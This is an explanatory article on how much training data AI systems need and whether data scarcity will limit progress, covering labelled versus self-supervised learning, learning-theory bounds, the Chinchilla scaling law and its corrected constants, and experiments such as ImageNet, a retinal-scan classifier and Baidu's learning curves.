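# How much data AI systems need, and whether data will limit their progress

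## Training data, labels and why they might limit AI

Training data are the examples from which a machine-learning system learns. Nearly every well-known AI system of the last decade, from programs that read medical scans to chatbots, owes its abilities mostly to such examples and only in small part to rules written by programmers. Training sets vary enormously in size. CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs that university courses still use, holds 50,000 training images. Meta trained its language model Llama 3.1 on more than 15 trillion word-sized pieces of text.

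Numbers of that size have led many researchers to ask whether data will limit AI. Some worry that AI developers may run out of human-written text. Others worry that AI systems learn too slowly. A system that needs thousands of examples of each thing it learns will do badly wherever fewer have been recorded. Both worries matter most for general systems, which can do many kinds of task, including ones they had no separate training for. A narrow system, which does a single task such as reading retinal scans, needs data only for that task.

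### A photograph and its label

Li, Adeli and colleagues (2026), in *Image Classification with Linear Classifiers*, a Stanford lecture, point out that there is no obvious way to write a program by hand that tells photographs of cats, cars and frogs apart, as there is for sorting a list of numbers. To a computer, a colour photograph 800 pixels wide and 600 high is 1.44 million whole numbers between 0 and 255, and all of them change when the camera moves. So the programmer collects many photographs, and a person attaches the correct answer, called a label, to each one.

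In training, the program first guesses what an image shows. It combines the image's pixel numbers with adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, to produce a score for each category. In the lecture's example, a photograph of a cat scores 3.2 for "cat", 5.1 for "car" and −1.7 for "frog", so the program wrongly guesses "car". A standard formula (raise *e* to the power of each score, then divide each result by their total) turns these scores into probabilities of about 13% for cat, 87% for car and almost nothing for frog.

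The training procedure uses the label to measure the program's error. Because a person has marked the photograph "cat", the procedure takes the probability the program gave to "cat" and computes its negative logarithm, −ln 0.13, which is about 2.04. This number is called the loss. If the program had given "cat" a probability of 0.99, the loss would have been about 0.01.

In a review of the field, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) compare the parameters to knobs. For each knob, the learning algorithm calculates how much the loss would rise or fall if the knob turned slightly. It then turns every knob a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and moves on to the next few photographs. One pass over the whole dataset is called an epoch, and training may take many epochs. At the end, the programmer measures performance on photographs that weren't used in training, because a program could do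 well on the old ones just by storing them.

Without a label, this procedure cannot compute a loss or work out which way to adjust the weights, so it cannot learn from an unlabelled photograph of a cat. A person or some process has to supply every label. LeCun and his co-authors wrote in 2015 that a typical system might have hundreds of millions of weights, and hundreds of millions of labelled examples to train them with.

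### A sentence without a label

Language models avoid the need for hand-labelled data because the text itself supplies the correct answer. A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability for each word that might come next. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a model is given "So long and thanks for" and puts 44% on "all", 33% on "the" and 15% on "your". The next word in the text is "all", so the loss is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82, and training adjusts the knobs as it did for the cat.

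Nobody had to annotate the sentence, because its writer had already supplied the answer. The same six words also give four more exercises, such as predicting "long" from "so" and "and" from "so long". Jurafsky and Martin explain that the procedure feeds in the true words at every step, whatever the model predicted, and averages the losses. Taking the answers from the text itself is called self-supervised learning. Krishna and Kamath (2026), in *Large Language Models*, a University of Washington lecture, describe it as getting "labels for free", and say researchers adopted it because more data helped but labelled data were expensive and limited.

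No one has to be paid to label the training text, but people did have to write it, usually for some other purpose and over decades, so the supply can still run short.

Predicting words can teach a model a lot. A model that reliably finishes sentences like "The square root of 4 is" and "The author of *A Room of One's Own* is" has learned some arithmetic and some literary history, and nobody had to build a dataset for either. This is a large part of why language models became general systems.

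Language models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024), a study from the research institute Epoch AI, puts the average English token at about 0.8 of a word. Other languages can need more tokens per word. For example, one German title in the textbook has 12 words and 27 tokens. Developers describe a model by its number of parameters and the number of tokens it was trained on. Multiplying these two numbers together and then by six gives roughly the training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters and about 15 trillion training tokens, took about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

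### Pretraining, post-training and reinforcement learning

Language models are first trained to predict the next word in a huge and mostly unlabelled body of text, a stage called pretraining. A model that has only been pretrained is awkward to use. Jurafsky and Martin give an early example in which a user asked for an explanation of the moon landing for a six-year-old, and the model responded with a similar request about the theory of gravity. The response was a reasonable continuation of the text but didn't answer the user's request.

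Developers fix this in post-training, which covers everything after pretraining and uses labels again. Some of the data are demonstrations, which consist of tens or hundreds of thousands of instructions, each with a good response. Some are ratings, in which a person (or another model) picks the better of two responses.

Post-training now also includes reinforcement learning on tasks whose results can be checked. For example, a school problem might ask how many cups of seed someone needs to give the birds one cup a day from December through February. The model writes out a solution, and a program rewards it if the final answer is 90. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make solutions like the rewarded ones more likely. People still have to supply problems and a reliable check, but the model produces the worked solutions it learns from.

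### Four quantities called "data"

Discussions of how much data AI needs often go wrong because the word covers several different things.

The data a narrow AI system needs is usually measured by the number of labels per task. CIFAR-10, for example, has 50,000 labelled images for ten categories. The number matters because each label takes time or money to produce, and a new task generally needs a new set of labels.

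For a language model, the usual figure is the number of tokens of unlabelled text used to train it. That figure is far larger than the number of labels used to teach a model a single task, but it covers all the thousands of tasks the language model can later do. Comparing 15 trillion tokens with 50,000 labels therefore doesn't show that language models learn hundreds of millions of times more slowly.

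A token count can also include repeated text. *Thinking Augmented Pre-training* (2025) reports an experiment in which a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 40 billion tokens by going through a dataset of 10 billion tokens four times. Its scores levelled off or rose only slowly as the unique tokens ran out. The number of unique tokens is the relevant figure for judging whether the world has enough text, while the cost of training depends on the total, including repeats.

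In reinforcement learning, a model that tries each of 10,000 human-written problems a hundred times produces a million attempts. Generating more attempts takes computing time, and adding problems takes human effort when people write them. A shortage of web text doesn't directly limit the number of attempts or problems.

### Why no single number exists

The number of examples an AI system needs to learn a task, such as recognising a cat or writing a decent summary, depends on the level of performance required, the model and training method, and what the model learned beforehand.

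The amount of data a system needs depends partly on how well it must perform, as 80% accuracy takes fewer examples than 99%. It also depends on the model. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, explain that loss depends on model size as well as on the amount of data, so within limits a larger model can reach the same loss with less text. The training method can matter as much. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) restricted its models to 200 million tokens of web text and looked for the best way to use them with unlimited computing power. It estimated that the ordinary training recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to match the best recipe found. The test was small, and the factor may not carry over to the largest models.

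Prior training makes it even harder to say how much data a task needs. Before about 2019, the normal way to build a system that could decide whether a film review was positive was to label many reviews and train a classifier on them. Now a user can ask a pretrained language model, with no new labels. The user needs less data than before, but the total is higher if it includes the enormous body of text used to train the model. Anyone making a claim about data efficiency (how little data a learner needs for a given performance) therefore has to specify which data they are counting.

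### The argument for a data limit

The case that data will hold back general systems runs roughly as follows:

1. The capability of AI systems has grown with the amount of data in their training.
2. Usable data are finite, or costly to make.
3. No substitute for new data works well enough.
4. So progress towards more general systems will slow.

**Capability has grown with data.** Theory, experiments that vary the amount of data, and the historical record all support this. Researchers have fitted formulas, known as scaling laws, in which loss falls smoothly as models and datasets grow. The historical evidence is less clear. The International AI Safety Report 2026, a survey by more than 100 experts, attributes recent progress to more compute, better algorithms, and larger and better datasets, according to a summary by the legal blog Inside Privacy. Because all of these rose together, the historical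 record can't show how much data contributed, and controlled experiments are better for measuring that. The same report, as quoted in the blog post *AI Safety* (2026), finds that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after a model's initial training. This weakens the argument if "data" means web pages, but much less if it includes expert demonstrations and well-made problems, which developers also have to obtain.

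**Usable data are finite or costly.** Some companies have to buy or record their data. *Pre-training under infinite compute* cites estimates that the text on the web grows by 3% a year, while the compute used for pretraining grows fourfold. At those rates, five years would bring 16% more text and about a thousand times more compute. Rogelberg (2025) reported that Elon Musk said AI models had already exhausted all human-made data. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimate of a usable stock of about 300 trillion tokens, some twenty times what Llama 3.1 used.

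The world total is also a poor guide to whether there is enough data for a particular language or use. Stan (2026) reports in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* that Chinese makes up only 1.3% of web content, and that the Chinese government now plans to build national AI datasets by 2028. Robotics started with even less data. Lorica (2026) observes in *Something changed in how AI gets fed* that text and images had accumulated for decades before anyone trained a model on them, while robots had no comparable store of physical experience.

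The argument that data will limit AI assumes that no substitute for new text works well enough, which is probably its most disputed step. Developers can repeat the text they have, generate new text with a model (synthetic data), use images and video, find methods that learn more from less, or rely on reinforcement learning. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites earlier work in which up to four passes over the same text were nearly as good as fresh text, after which the benefit faded quickly. Under a common rule, the best amount of text grows with the square root of compute. If compute grows fourfold each year, the need for text doubles each year, so four passes would cover about two years of growth. After that, developers would need the other substitutes.

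Opinions differ on the ways around a data shortage. In *Back to the future*, a lecture on data-efficient language models, Hashimoto argues that even people who see reinforcement learning as the solution will still need better data efficiency. Villalobos and colleagues, whose estimates many people cite as proof that a shortage will stall progress, expect efforts to get around it to succeed because scarcity will attract investment. Experiments with repeated and machine-made text can test directly whether such efforts work. A child learns to talk from far less language than a chatbot gets, which shows that much more efficient learning is possible, though perhaps not with present methods.

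**Progress will slow.** Even if everything above holds, progress need not stop. In an interview quoted by Techopedia, Villalobos said that if chatbots use up the available data and there are no further advances in data efficiency, "relative stagnation" should follow, with models improving slowly. But even if text runs short, general systems could keep improving by attempting tasks whose results a program can check. To rule this out, someone would have to show that such training soon runs out of good tasks, or that it fails to carry over to work no program can check. Some forecasts relevant to this step are now old enough to compare with what happened.

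## Theory: how much data learning needs

Mathematicians studied how many examples a learner needs long before language models existed. Their results show that the number can't be determined without specifying what the learner assumes beforehand. For language models, researchers have instead fitted formulas to the results of hundreds of training runs. One of these formulas, the Chinchilla law, can be used to calculate how much less training text a larger model could use to match a smaller one's performance.

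### Classical bounds

Imagine a program that has to learn which mushrooms are poisonous from ten yes/no questions (is the cap red, does it have gills, and so on). Suppose a mushroom is poisonous when certain questions have the answer yes and certain others have the answer no, and the rest don't matter. For each question, a rule can require a yes, require a no, or ignore the answer, so there are 3^10 = 59,049 possible rules. Learning theorists call this set of rules the hypothesis class. The program looks at labelled mushrooms and picks any rule that agrees with all of them.

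The danger is that a bad rule agrees with the examples by luck. Call a rule bad if it is wrong about more than a fraction ε of mushrooms. The chance that a bad rule gets m random examples all right is at most (1 − ε)^m, which is no more than e^(−εm). If the class contains H rules, the chance that any bad rule survives is at most H times that. Requiring this chance to be no more than δ, and solving for m, gives

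m ≥ (ln H + ln(1/δ)) / ε

For an error of at most 5%, with 95% confidence, the program needs (10.99 + 3.00) / 0.05, or about 280 mushrooms. For an error of at most 1%, it needs about 1,400. Going from ten questions to twenty raises the number of rules to 3.5 billion, but the number of examples needed for a 5% error rises only to about 500, because the formula uses the logarithm of H. If the labels contain mistakes, so that no rule is perfect, the standard bound grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε.

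The bound stops being useful when the class is very large. Ten yes-or-no questions can describe 1,024 different mushrooms, so there are 2^1,024 ways to sort them into poisonous and safe. If the program has to consider all of these, the bound rises to more than 14,000 examples, far more than the number of different mushrooms.

Deep networks have the same problem. A network with a million parameters, each stored in 16 bits, can represent up to 2^16,000,000 functions, so the formula puts the number of examples needed at about 220 million. Yet networks of roughly this size learn to classify CIFAR-10 photographs well from 50,000. In 2017 Zhang and colleagues gave the CIFAR-10 photographs random labels and found that standard networks could still learn almost all of those labels. With the true labels, the same networks also did well on new photographs. A bound that depends only on which functions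 a network can represent is the same in both cases, so it cannot explain the difference. The bound is correct, but it has to hold even for the worst function that fits the examples, and training on real data usually finds a much better one.

### Prior assumptions

Suppose the program has seen half of the 1,024 mushrooms, and every rule for sorting them into poisonous and safe is equally likely. For any mushroom it hasn't seen, exactly half of the rules that fit the examples so far label it poisonous. No method can do better on the unseen mushrooms than tossing a coin. This is a simple version of the no-free-lunch theorem. Learning works in practice because some rules are much more likely than others, and successful learners favour the likely ones.

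Bayesian statistics makes this exact by giving each rule a probability, called a prior, before the program sees any examples. If the program always picks the surviving rule with the highest prior, ln(1/p) can replace ln H in the bound, where p is the prior of the true rule. A program that gives the true rule a prior of 1% needs about 150 mushrooms, while one that gives all 2^1,024 rules the same prior needs more than 14,000 for the same guarantee.

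An essay on the forum LessWrong, *dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, concludes that data efficiency is poorly defined unless someone specifies the prior. It argues that a learner with a flat prior over a vast set of hypotheses needs an enormous amount of data even for simple tasks, while a learner with good representations needs only a few examples. A reader objected that Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that considers every possible computer program and favours short ones, needs a lot of data only when what it has to learn is very complex. Other readers answered that favouring short programs is itself a strong prior. The method also needs infinite computing power, so nobody can run it. Still, it suggests that general learning doesn't require huge amounts of data in principle, and that computation can replace some of the data.

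In a neural network, the prior comes from the network's design, the training procedure and whatever the network learned earlier. That earlier learning is why a pretrained language model can judge film reviews with no new labels. Pretraining itself starts from random parameters and uses most of the data.

### Why error falls as a power of data

As language models are trained on more text, their loss approaches a floor, and the gap above the floor shrinks roughly as a power of the amount of data, so each tenfold increase in data multiplies the gap by about the same fraction. The mushroom bound also gives a power law, with error falling as 1/m, but language models improve much more slowly.

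One explanation is that language has a long tail of rare facts and skills. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, suppose that prediction depends on many separate skills, each of which a model either has or lacks. Most skills are rarely useful, and the k-th most common one is needed with a frequency proportional to 1/k^(s+1). A model learns a skill once it has seen some fixed number of examples that use it, so with D examples it learns roughly the D^(1/(s+1)) most common skills. The skills it hasn't learned cause an excess loss proportional to their total frequency, which shrinks as 1/D^(s/(s+1)). If s is 0.4, a model with ten times as much data learns about five times as many skills, and its excess loss falls by roughly half.

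Michaud and his co-authors tested this on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks, which appeared with the frequencies just described (s was 0.4). In each subtask, a small network had to determine whether an odd number of three particular bits were ones. As the training set grew from 10,000 to 5 million examples, the network learned individual subtasks fairly suddenly, while its average loss fell smoothly. So loss can fall smoothly even when a model gains abilities suddenly. The evidence from real language models is weaker. Loss on most tokens improved at several model sizes instead of dropping once, which fits the theory only if most predictions use many skills together.

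Other researchers have tried to derive the power law from the statistics of text. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) starts from Zipf's law, the observation that a few words are very common and most are rare. With some further assumptions, this implies that the number of different words in a text grows as a power of its length, that the information in the text grows similarly, and that loss therefore follows a power law.

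Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) went further and predicted the exponent in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*. They argue that more data lets a model use words from further back. The correlation between two tokens weakens with the distance n between them, roughly as 1/n^c. In a dataset of D tokens, random noise hides any correlation weaker than about 1/√D, so the model can use distances up to about D^(1/(2c)). Seeing further back makes the next token less uncertain, and the remaining uncertainty above the floor falls as 1/n^g. With more data, that remaining uncertainty should therefore fall as 1/D^(g/(2c)). They measured g and c in a collection of machine-written children's stories and a collection of Wikipedia articles, and the predicted exponents closely matched those of models they trained from scratch. Both collections are tiny by current standards,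 so it is unknown whether the match holds for trillions of tokens.

A geometric explanation relies on the data's intrinsic dimension, d, which is the number of ways in which examples really vary. A photograph may consist of 1.44 million numbers, but photographs of a cup on a turntable differ only in the cup's angle, so their intrinsic dimension is 1. A learner predicts a new example by interpolating between nearby ones, so the examples need to be close together. Halving the distance between neighbours takes four times as many examples if d is 2, and 1,024 times as many if d is 10. If error shrinks in proportion to that distance, it falls as 1/D^(1/d), where D is the number of examples, or somewhat faster for smooth patterns. Cagnetta and colleagues cite work by Sharma and Kaplan (2020) that links test error to intrinsic dimension in this way.

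These explanations could all be partly right, and we can't distinguish between them from a straight line on a logarithmic chart. Cagnetta and colleagues also cite experiments in which power laws appeared even though the data contained no obvious power law, and work by Sorscher and others (2022) in which careful selection of training examples beat the usual power law. The exponent therefore depends on which examples the model gets.

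### The Chinchilla law

The best-known formula for language models comes from Google DeepMind. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens.

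E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can be sure how a sentence will continue. No amount of data or computing power can remove this loss.

A/N^α is the extra loss from limiting the model to N parameters, which would remain even if the model could train on unlimited text.

B/D^β is the part of the loss that comes from limited data. Hoffmann and colleagues assume that the model sees each token once, so this term reflects both the limited sample of language and the limited number of training steps. General theory about this kind of training suggests that the term can't shrink faster than 1/√D. They published exponents of α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, so the term actually shrank considerably more slowly than that.

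A developer with a fixed training compute C has to choose N and D so that 6ND = C. Making the model 1% larger then means training on about 1% less text. The larger model lowers the size term by about α% of its value, and the missing text raises the data term by about β% of its value. If one change is bigger than the other, the developer can lower the loss by shifting compute towards parameters or towards text. At the best split the changes cancel:

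αA/N^α = βB/D^β

The same result follows from calculus. If x = ln N, then ln D = ln(C/6) − x for a fixed C. The derivative of L with respect to x is −αA/N^α + βB/D^β, which is zero when αA/N^α = βB/D^β. The second derivative is positive, so this is a minimum. Solving for N and D gives a best model size that grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and a best amount of text that grows as C^(α/(α+β)). When α and β are about equal, both grow roughly as the square root of compute.

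This contradicted *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI, 2020), which had recommended that a developer with ten times more compute train a model 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times more text. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their rule by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on a wide range of tests.

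The published constants turned out to be wrong, though. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the colours of a chart in the original paper and fitted the formula again. They got

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

DeepMind's original fitting program stopped too early, and rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 made the published constants less accurate. Those constants implied a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, which was inconsistent with the 20 that DeepMind used for Chinchilla. The new constants give a ratio of about 20.

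With the corrected constants, Chinchilla's size term is 0.081 and its data term is 0.075. Multiplying each by its exponent gives 0.0283 and 0.0275, which are almost equal, as the best split between size and data requires. For Gopher, the size term is 0.05 and the data term is 0.13, so the model was too large for the amount of text it was trained on.

The corrected exponents also fit the long-tail theory poorly. In the version by Michaud and colleagues, a parameter exponent of 0.348 implies a data exponent of 0.348/1.348, or 0.26, well below the 0.37 in the new fit. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) similarly reports that the theory usually underestimates how fast loss falls with more training steps.

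### How much data a larger model can save

A developer who is short of text could build a larger model instead, but the Chinchilla law limits how much this helps.

Start with a model at the best split of compute. There the size term equals β/α times the data term, so the two terms together come to (1 + β/α) × B/D^β. Now let the model become infinitely large. The size term disappears, and the data term alone can be as big as both terms were before. If D′ is the smaller amount of text that gives the same loss, then

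B/D′^β = (1 + β/α) × B/D^β

D/D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β)

The factor by which an infinitely large model could reduce Chinchilla's training data depends only on the exponents, because A, B and E cancel. With the published exponents of 0.34 and 0.28, the factor is 1.824^3.57, or about 8.5. With the corrected exponents, it is 2.052^2.73, or about 7.1. Even an infinitely large model would therefore need roughly 200 billion tokens to match Chinchilla.

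Most of the saving comes early, and the compute bill rises quickly. These figures use the corrected exponents:

| Model size, relative to the best split | Text needed for the same loss | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 100% | 1× |
| 10× | 29% | 2.9× |
| 100× | 19% | 19× |
| Infinite | 14% | Infinite |

Fits to other text give similar factors. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted a common exponent of 0.353 to results on a different web dataset, which gives a factor of 7.1. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) got quite different exponents from newer data, 0.283 for parameters and 0.435 for text, but the factor is again about 8.5. Their estimates are uncertain, and combining the ends of their confidence intervals gives factors from 6 to 13.

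How much text a larger model could save depends heavily on the starting point. Companies often train a small model on far more text than the best split calls for, because a small model is cheaper to run. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 at about 1,875 tokens per parameter. If the corrected constants applied to it, an infinitely large model could match its loss with about 90 billion tokens instead of 15 trillion, or about 170 times fewer. A model with about 34 billion parameters would achieve most of that reduction, needing 650 billion tokens. The token counts of small models are therefore a poor guide to how much text their performance requires. These estimates are rough, because *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) found that the usual fitting procedure exaggerates the benefit of extra text in runs like this.

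In the essay *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Dwarkesh Patel rounds the factor from this calculation to 10 and uses it to argue that size alone can't explain why people learn from so much less data. The factor is always finite, but it would be 1,024 if both exponents were 0.1, so Patel goes too far in adding that different constants wouldn't change the nature of the result. The case for a small factor depends on the exponents that researchers have measured.

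### What the calculation assumes

The calculation extrapolates from a formula fitted to models of up to 16 billion parameters to an infinitely large model. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, give good reason for caution. They searched for other constants that fitted four published sets of training runs at least as well as those from the standard procedure. At 300 times the largest compute in the data, these fits differed by factors of 14 to 146 in the compute predicted to reach a given loss. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) likewise found that the Chinchilla formula fitted its own data well but predicted much larger runs badly. The advice on how to split compute between model size and data seems more reliable, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that it held under various changes to the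 original analysis. The factor of 7 or 8.5 relies on extrapolating much further from the data than that advice does.

The calculation also assumes that the size term and the data term are added together. Some researchers instead raise their sum to a further power before adding E. The algebra above still holds, because equal loss still means an equal sum, but the fitted exponents may differ. Kaplan and colleagues' 2020 formula can be written this way, and with their exponents the factor is only a little over 2. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), model size and unique text jointly limit the number of skills a model can learn, so the benefit of a larger model depends on how much text there is. Parameters cannot fully replace text under any of these alternatives.

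Another assumption is that the model trains on each token only once. Lovelace and colleagues found that large models overfit repeated text faster than small ones, so the simple formula fits badly when developers repeat text.

The constants apply to one way of training. A better method or better text could lower B or raise β, and the limit on what extra parameters can do would apply to neither change. Halving the data term takes 6.7 times as much text with β at 0.366, but would take four times as much if a new method raised β to 0.5. Hoffmann and colleagues urged researchers to look for methods with higher exponents. The small-scale results in *Pre-training under infinite compute* suggest there is room for improvement.

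## Experiments with labelled datasets for single tasks

Years before the Chinchilla law, researchers were measuring how error falls as a training set grows, mostly with systems that learned one task from labelled examples. Their experiments give fairly clear estimates of how much data a narrow system needs. The amount rises quickly with accuracy, and halving the error can take anywhere from a few times to thousands of times as much data.

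### ImageNet

In 2009, computer scientists introduced ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that they wanted to cover most English nouns. In 2010, PASCAL VOC, the usual test for image recognition, still had only 19,737 images in 20 categories.

*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the team built ImageNet. They took their categories from WordNet, a dictionary database that groups words with the same meaning, and searched for each one on several image search engines. Each engine returned at most about a thousand pictures per query, so the team varied the queries. For "whippet" they also tried "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound", and they translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian.

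Many of the pictures that came back were wrong, so the team hired people to check them through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where workers do small online tasks for pay. Each worker read the definition of a category and picked out the pictures that matched it from a set of candidates. Several workers voted on each picture because people make mistakes and disagree about difficult categories. Five votes might be needed to confirm that a picture showed a Burmese cat, but fewer to confirm that it showed a cat. To find out how much agreement a category needed, the team first had at least ten workers vote on a sample of its pictures.

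Checking whether a picture matches a given category is quick. In *Neglected Free Lunch* (2023), a later project to relabel ImageNet, paid crowd workers checked a page of 48 candidate images in about two minutes, or 2.6 seconds per image. At that speed, checking 1.28 million images once would take roughly 900 hours. Collecting several votes per image and checking pictures that end up rejected add to this time, but the work needs no special training.

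By August 2014 ImageNet held 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories, or about 650 per category. Independent reviewers checked the images in 80 categories and found that 99.7% of the labels were correct.

The team also ran a yearly competition with 1,000 of the categories. From 2012 the training set had 1,281,167 images, with 732 to 1,300 in each category. A program could name five categories for each test image, and was counted correct if one matched the label. The winners had error rates of 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. In 2012 Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, of the University of Toronto, entered a neural network with 60 million parameters and had an error rate of 16.4%, while the next best team had 26.2%. Nearly all the teams used similar networks the following year.

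The large dataset made it practical to train a network of that size, but the ten-point lead in 2012 came from the method, since every team had the same training images. The Toronto group also submitted a version trained on extra images from the rest of ImageNet, which lowered the error only to 15.3%. The competition's training set stayed the same over the next two years, but the best error rate dropped to 11.7% in 2013 and then almost halved in 2014.

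### A system that reads retinal scans

Labels cost much more when only a specialist can supply them. Diabetes can damage the blood vessels at the back of the eye (diabetic retinopathy), and most guidelines recommend regular screening. In *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm*, Gulshan, Peng and colleagues (2016) trained a network at Google to pick out "referable" cases, those serious enough to send to an eye specialist.

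The dataset contained 128,175 photographs of retinas from a US screening programme and three eye hospitals in India. Over eight months, 54 paid US ophthalmologists and final-year trainees graded the photographs, and each photograph received three to seven grades. The graders averaged 9,774 images each, or about 528,000 grades in total, and one person graded 62,508.

The network had 22 million parameters. Starting its training from the parameters of a network trained on ImageNet, rather than from random numbers, improved the results. The team tested it on 9,963 new photographs from the US programme and 1,748 from three hospitals in France. Seven or eight ophthalmologists graded each photograph, and the majority decision counted as the right answer.

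The area under the curve, a standard measure of accuracy, was about 0.99 on both test sets. This means the network gives a random referable photograph a higher score than a random non-referable one about 99% of the time. A clinic also has to choose a cut-off score. With one suited to screening, the network caught 97.5% of referable cases in the US photographs (its sensitivity) and cleared 93.4% of the rest (its specificity). For the French photographs, the figures were 96.1% and 93.9%.

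Gulshan and colleagues then retrained the network on random samples of between 208 and 103,698 images and compared specificity at a fixed sensitivity of 97%. Performance on this measure levelled off at around 60,000 images, of which about 17,000 were referable. One grade per training image worked about as well as several. Extra grades did help in the tuning set, a separate group of images used to decide when to stop training and to measure performance. Performance was 36% lower when each tuning image had one grade instead of all its grades, an average of 4.5.

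If both savings worked in combination, 60,000 grades might have trained a similar network, about a ninth of the number the doctors supplied. Gulshan and colleagues tested each saving separately, so this is a guess. They also thought images from new clinics might improve the network further, even though more images from the same clinics had stopped helping.

This work produced a system that detects only diabetic retinopathy and a related swelling of the retina, and it can miss any other eye disease. Repeating the work for thousands of tasks would have been hugely expensive, so the need for labels seemed a serious obstacle to general systems.

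### Learning curves

A learning curve shows how error changes with the number of training examples. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu measured these curves for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. Language modelling needs no labels, but they treated it the same way as the other tasks.

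For each task, the researchers shuffled a large dataset and cut it into samples, each about twice as large as the one before. They looked for the best model size for each sample, trained the models, and tested them all on the same held-out examples. The data included 4.5 million pairs of German and English sentences, up to 800 ImageNet images per category, and almost 12,000 hours of transcribed speech. The experiments used roughly 50 years of processor time, spread over many machines.

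On very small samples the models could only guess. With fewer than about 25 images per category, or 25,000 in total, the ImageNet networks did no better than chance. (These networks started from random parameters, and pretrained ones need far fewer labels.) Above that size, error fell as a power of the number of examples n:

error = a / n^b

Here a and b are constants for the task. Halving the error requires multiplying n by 2^(1/b), which is about 7 if b is 0.35 and about 20,000 if b is 0.07. Hestness and colleagues found values of b across roughly this range.

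| Task | What counts as error | Exponent b | Data needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Loss | 0.35 | 7 times |
| Images | Wrong first guess | 0.309 | 9 times |
| Speech | Wrong characters | 0.299 | 10 times |
| Translation | Wrong tokens | 0.128 | 220 times |
| Predicting words | Loss | 0.0656 | 39,000 times |

The figures at the bottom of the table are sensitive to the exponent: changing it from 0.07 to 0.0656 nearly doubles the amount of data. These figures also go far beyond the experiment, in which the largest sample of text for word prediction was 400 times the smallest. The fit for word prediction has no separate term for the loss that can't be removed. The Chinchilla law has one, which helps explain why its exponent for data (0.37) is so much higher. The word-prediction curve is a reasonable summary of the models of 2017, but not a reliable forecast that language models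 need 39,000 times more text.

Hestness and colleagues also compared different network designs. A better design lowered the whole curve without making it steeper. This can still save a lot of data, especially where the curve is nearly flat. On the image curve, cutting wrong first guesses by 10% is worth about 40% more labels. On the word curve, cutting the loss by 10% is worth about five times as much text. The exponent for ImageNet's five-guess error was 0.488, and at that rate the improvement in the competition between 2012 and 2013 was worth about as much as doubling the training set.

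A curve can also flatten because the model is too small. A speech model with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving after about 170 hours of audio, and one with 6 million stopped after about 860 hours. The retinal network's plateau at 60,000 images could have a similar cause, or it could come from disagreement among the doctors who define the right answers, which makes improvement hard to measure past a certain point. On the US test photographs, all eight ophthalmologists agreed on only 19.6% of the referable cases.

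### Three hundred million automatic labels

A company can generate labels automatically instead of paying people to do it, and accept that many will be wrong. In *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era*, Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues (2017) tried this with an internal Google dataset of 300 million images, about 250 times the size of the ImageNet competition's training set. Software used text on web pages, links between pages and the behaviour of users to assign 375 million labels in 18,291 categories. About 20% of the labels were wrong. For example, the software confused tortoises with tortoise-shell glasses.

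Researchers trained networks on random samples of 10, 30 and 100 million images from a larger dataset, and on the full dataset, then trained them further on standard tasks with human labels. One task was object detection, which involves finding every object in a photograph and drawing a box around it. Scores rose by roughly the same amount each time the number of images tripled. Over this narrow range, that logarithmic pattern is hard to distinguish from a power law with a small exponent.

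The gains were small for so much data. Accuracy on ImageNet rose from 77.5% to 79.2%, a relative reduction in error of about 8%. The exponent of 0.309 implies that adding the same number of ImageNet images would have reduced the error by more than 80%. The wrong labels are one reason for the gap. The new images also came from a different mix of categories, and the network made only four passes over them, which took two months on 50 processors. Sun and colleagues thought their results understated the value of the data because the network made so few passes.

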